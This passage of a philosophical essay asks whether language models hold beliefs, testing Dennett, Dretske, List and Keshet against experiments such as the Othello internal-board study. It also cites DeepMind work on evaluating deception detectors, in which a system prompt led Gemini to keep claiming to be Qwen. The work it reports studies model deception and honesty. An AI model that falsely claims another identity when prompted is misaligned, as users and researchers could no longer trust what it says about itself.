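Training a model on images as well as text is the most similar of these experiments to adding a sensor to a thermostat. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) report in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that GPT-4 and Gemini matched people better than the text-only models did on vision-related scales, particularly how concrete a thing is and how easy it is to imagine.

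*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, had already reported figures for OpenAI's two models. In the table below, 1 means that a model ordered the words as people did, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy a thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
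| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| How much people experience it through their feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 tended to gain most on the scales where people's ratings were most closely related to their ratings for sight, with a correlation of 0.77 across all 18 scales. The pattern weakened or disappeared when the researchers replaced sight with less visual scales, which suggests that the images made a difference.

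But GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI had published little about them. Gemini had also learned from images, yet it didn't reach the human standard on any sensory scale.

Training a model on pictures also differs from giving it a camera. Dennett's enriched thermostat has an eye in the room it heats, so it can respond when someone there starts to shiver. During training, a model receives pictures that people took of rooms it has no connection with.

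Models can also improve their sensory ratings without a new sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which models did better after further training on some of the human ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on 751 nouns and 14 scales. The strongest models rated the words about as well as people do when the question named the kind of experience to consider, but models still fell short of people when they had to come up with a word's properties themselves. These studies suggest that the low scores of GPT-3.5 and PaLM aren't a fixed limit. They also make high scores weaker evidence of sensory understanding, since a model can get them by learning how people answer.

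### A board inside the model

The ratings don't tell us what happens inside a model, which matters for Dretske's test. He asks whether an internal state controls behaviour because the system has learned to use what the state indicates. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment by Li and colleagues that partly tests this. It used Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs:

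1. The researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves from the moves so far. They never showed it a board.
2. They examined the numbers inside the model and found that these represented the position of the discs.
3. They changed the numbers that represented the position, and the model's predictions changed too.

The third step matters because a system may carry information that it never uses. For example, how long a heater runs depends on the outdoor temperature, but the thermostat doesn't use this information. A similar doubt applies to a 2023 study of Llama 2, a model from Meta. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use numbers inside the model to work out where places are and when things happened. Freire and colleagues reply that reading such information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

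The Othello model comes closer to passing Dretske's test than a thermostat does. Its internal board affects its predictions, and it presumably acquired the board during training because tracking the discs helps to predict legal moves. But the list of moves so far determines where every disc is, so the model's internal state can be read as being about the board or only about the list, just as a thermostat's closed contact can be read as being about the room or about the metal strip.

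It is also unclear whether training counts as learning in Dretske's sense, which matters because he denied that any beliefs are innate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that biologists can distinguish an animal's innate behaviour from what it learns during its life, but that there is no obvious way to draw this distinction for a language model. If training is like evolution, a model would have no beliefs in Dretske's sense when it began its first conversation, but it could already have many if training is like an animal's learning.

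Most of the world is harder to recover from text than an Othello board is. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that intercepts messages between two stranded people and learns to predict them well enough to take one person's place. Freire and colleagues explain that the octopus fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances it can't observe. *Language writ large* similarly argues that language models can't connect words to things, an ability people get from their senses and movements. It suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding comes from regularities in language itself.

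Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept's meaning depends on its role in inferences. For example, if something is a dog, we can infer that it is an animal. A model could learn such inferences from text, though Freire and colleagues doubt that what happens inside models is much like this kind of inference.

Piantadosi and Hill's view is more plausible for general beliefs than for beliefs about particular things. A model might learn from text alone that people in cold rooms want heating. But a belief that *this* room is cold seems to need some connection to the room, which even a plain thermostat has.

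### Whether useful belief-talk is evidence of belief

Dennett counts something as a believer if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. List proposes instead that if we can explain a system well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is evidence that it really has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. The evidence is especially strong if we can't explain the system without ascribing beliefs and goals to it.

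List doesn't think we have good enough evidence to regard a thermostat as an agent with beliefs and desires. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and chooses to turn on the heating, but we can also explain its behaviour mechanically, and perhaps more simply. He says much the same about a chess computer. But we often can't explain why people vote or go to work without mentioning what they believe and want. He thinks we already have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though he doesn't try to settle whether any of them has free will.

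For free will, List also requires that an agent have alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes, and wouldn't have raised it without that intention. Li and colleagues tested something similar when they changed the Othello model's internal board and the model's predictions changed, although a board position isn't a goal.

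Someone might object that saying a model has beliefs is only a convenient way of describing an algorithm. List replies that we can also describe a person as a collection of neurons, but that doesn't mean she has no beliefs. He also cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict tokens could still form beliefs, because accurate beliefs about the world might help it make those predictions.

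However, what we can explain without mentioning beliefs depends partly on our own abilities. List says that we could ascribe choices to an AI system if it were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. Nozick's Martians might find those explanations easy, and so might we, with better tools for studying models. List can answer that better tools would change our evidence but not the facts about the system. He could say something similar about Block's machine, which looks up all its replies in a stored table. Its conversation would give us good evidence of intelligence until we found out how it worked.

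### Beliefs that change with the prompt

List's argument applies to language models only if we can explain their behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to them. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is often harder than it is with people or animals. They were interested in methods for detecting when a model is trying to deceive someone, and researchers have to know what the model believes before they can test such a method. Their definition of belief is close to Dennett's.

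In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to make it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

The researchers got a different result with prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests. In one prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini's reply described the agent's posture and facial expression, in the style of a novel. When the researchers told Gemini after such prompts that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always said it was Gemini.

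Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the MASK prompts probably only got it to role-play. All four models they tested also rated the Qwen prompts much more plausible than the MASK ones.

People can also change a belief because of a plausible message. A man who wakes up in hospital with no memory may believe his name is Tom because a nurse says so. But most of our beliefs stay the same from one conversation to the next, while a model's apparent beliefs can change whenever someone writes a new prompt. McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs require that the beliefs don't change too quickly, and models do badly on this unless we treat each conversation as a separate believer.

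The researchers give two more reasons why it is hard to tell what a model believes. We can often work out what someone believes from what he wants and what he does. This is easy with a thermostat, because the dial shows its goal and we can see whether the heater is on. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so we have to guess its beliefs and desires together. And if a model only produces words, we can't check whether its other actions contradict them.

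List could reply that describing models as having beliefs still works well in many everyday cases, and Smith and colleagues agree. For example, a programmer might decide that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool. When he corrects it, he often gets the result he wants. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying models that can act as well as talk. If a model connected to a boiler turned up the heat while telling us that the room was already too warm, we would have some reason to doubt that it believed what it said.

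### Whether a model's words mean anything to the model

Keshet argues that language models have only derived intentionality, however useful it is to describe them as having beliefs. He says a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer because it learns only how tokens relate to each other.

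Training on images doesn't change his view. He cites studies in which models that accept pictures or sound make things up because they rely too much on text and too little on the pictures or sound. He also argues that a model doesn't make a choice when a program picks its next token at random. In one conversation it may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. He concludes that the people and institutions that build and use models are morally responsible for what the models do.

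List agrees that randomness isn't what makes something a choice. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. He and Keshet disagree about whether a model could make choices in some other way.

Keshet's description of training doesn't settle this. Natural selection doesn't aim at truth either, but it produced people with beliefs. Better models might make fuller use of images, but that alone wouldn't satisfy him. He replies to Dennett that predicting a system by ascribing beliefs to it doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. He gives a similar answer to functionalists, who hold that any state with the right causal role is a mental state. He says there is no evidence that a model's states mean anything to it, but he doesn't say what would count as evidence if neither behaviour nor functional organisation is enough.

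Jumbly Grindrod argues for the more limited claim that the *words* a model produces can be about the world. He relies on Millikan's theory that words have functions, which they perform by corresponding to how things are. Freire and colleagues answer that even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that the model has a mind. A printed sign with the words "The heating is off" is also about the heating, but nobody thinks the sign has beliefs.

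### Which positions the findings could change

Experiments can show whether a model passes Dennett's test or Dretske's. If ascribing beliefs to models never helped us predict what they do, Dennett would have to deny that they have beliefs. Smith and colleagues found that ascribing beliefs helps in some cases and is very difficult in others. If changing the Othello model's internal board had made no difference to its predictions, the model would have failed part of Dretske's test. But passing both tests would not show that either is a correct account of belief.

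The Othello experiment also gives a reason to doubt premise 2, that additions give a device only more of what it already has. Training gave the model an internal board that its makers hadn't designed. Data and computing power made this difference because training used them to change how the model works inside. A faster chip running a thermostat's old program wouldn't produce anything like that board.

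No result about behaviour or computation could be evidence against Searle's or Ross's argument. Suppose a future model rated words exactly as people do and kept an accurate record of everything in a house. Searle would say that he could carry out its program without understanding anything, and that adding cameras and motors wouldn't change this, as he said in answer to the robot reply. Ross would say that the model still wasn't adding, even if it never got a sum wrong. For the same reason, the failures of existing models don't support either argument. GPT-3.5's ratings for smell and movement were often unlike people's, but Searle would have denied that it understood the words even if every rating had matched.
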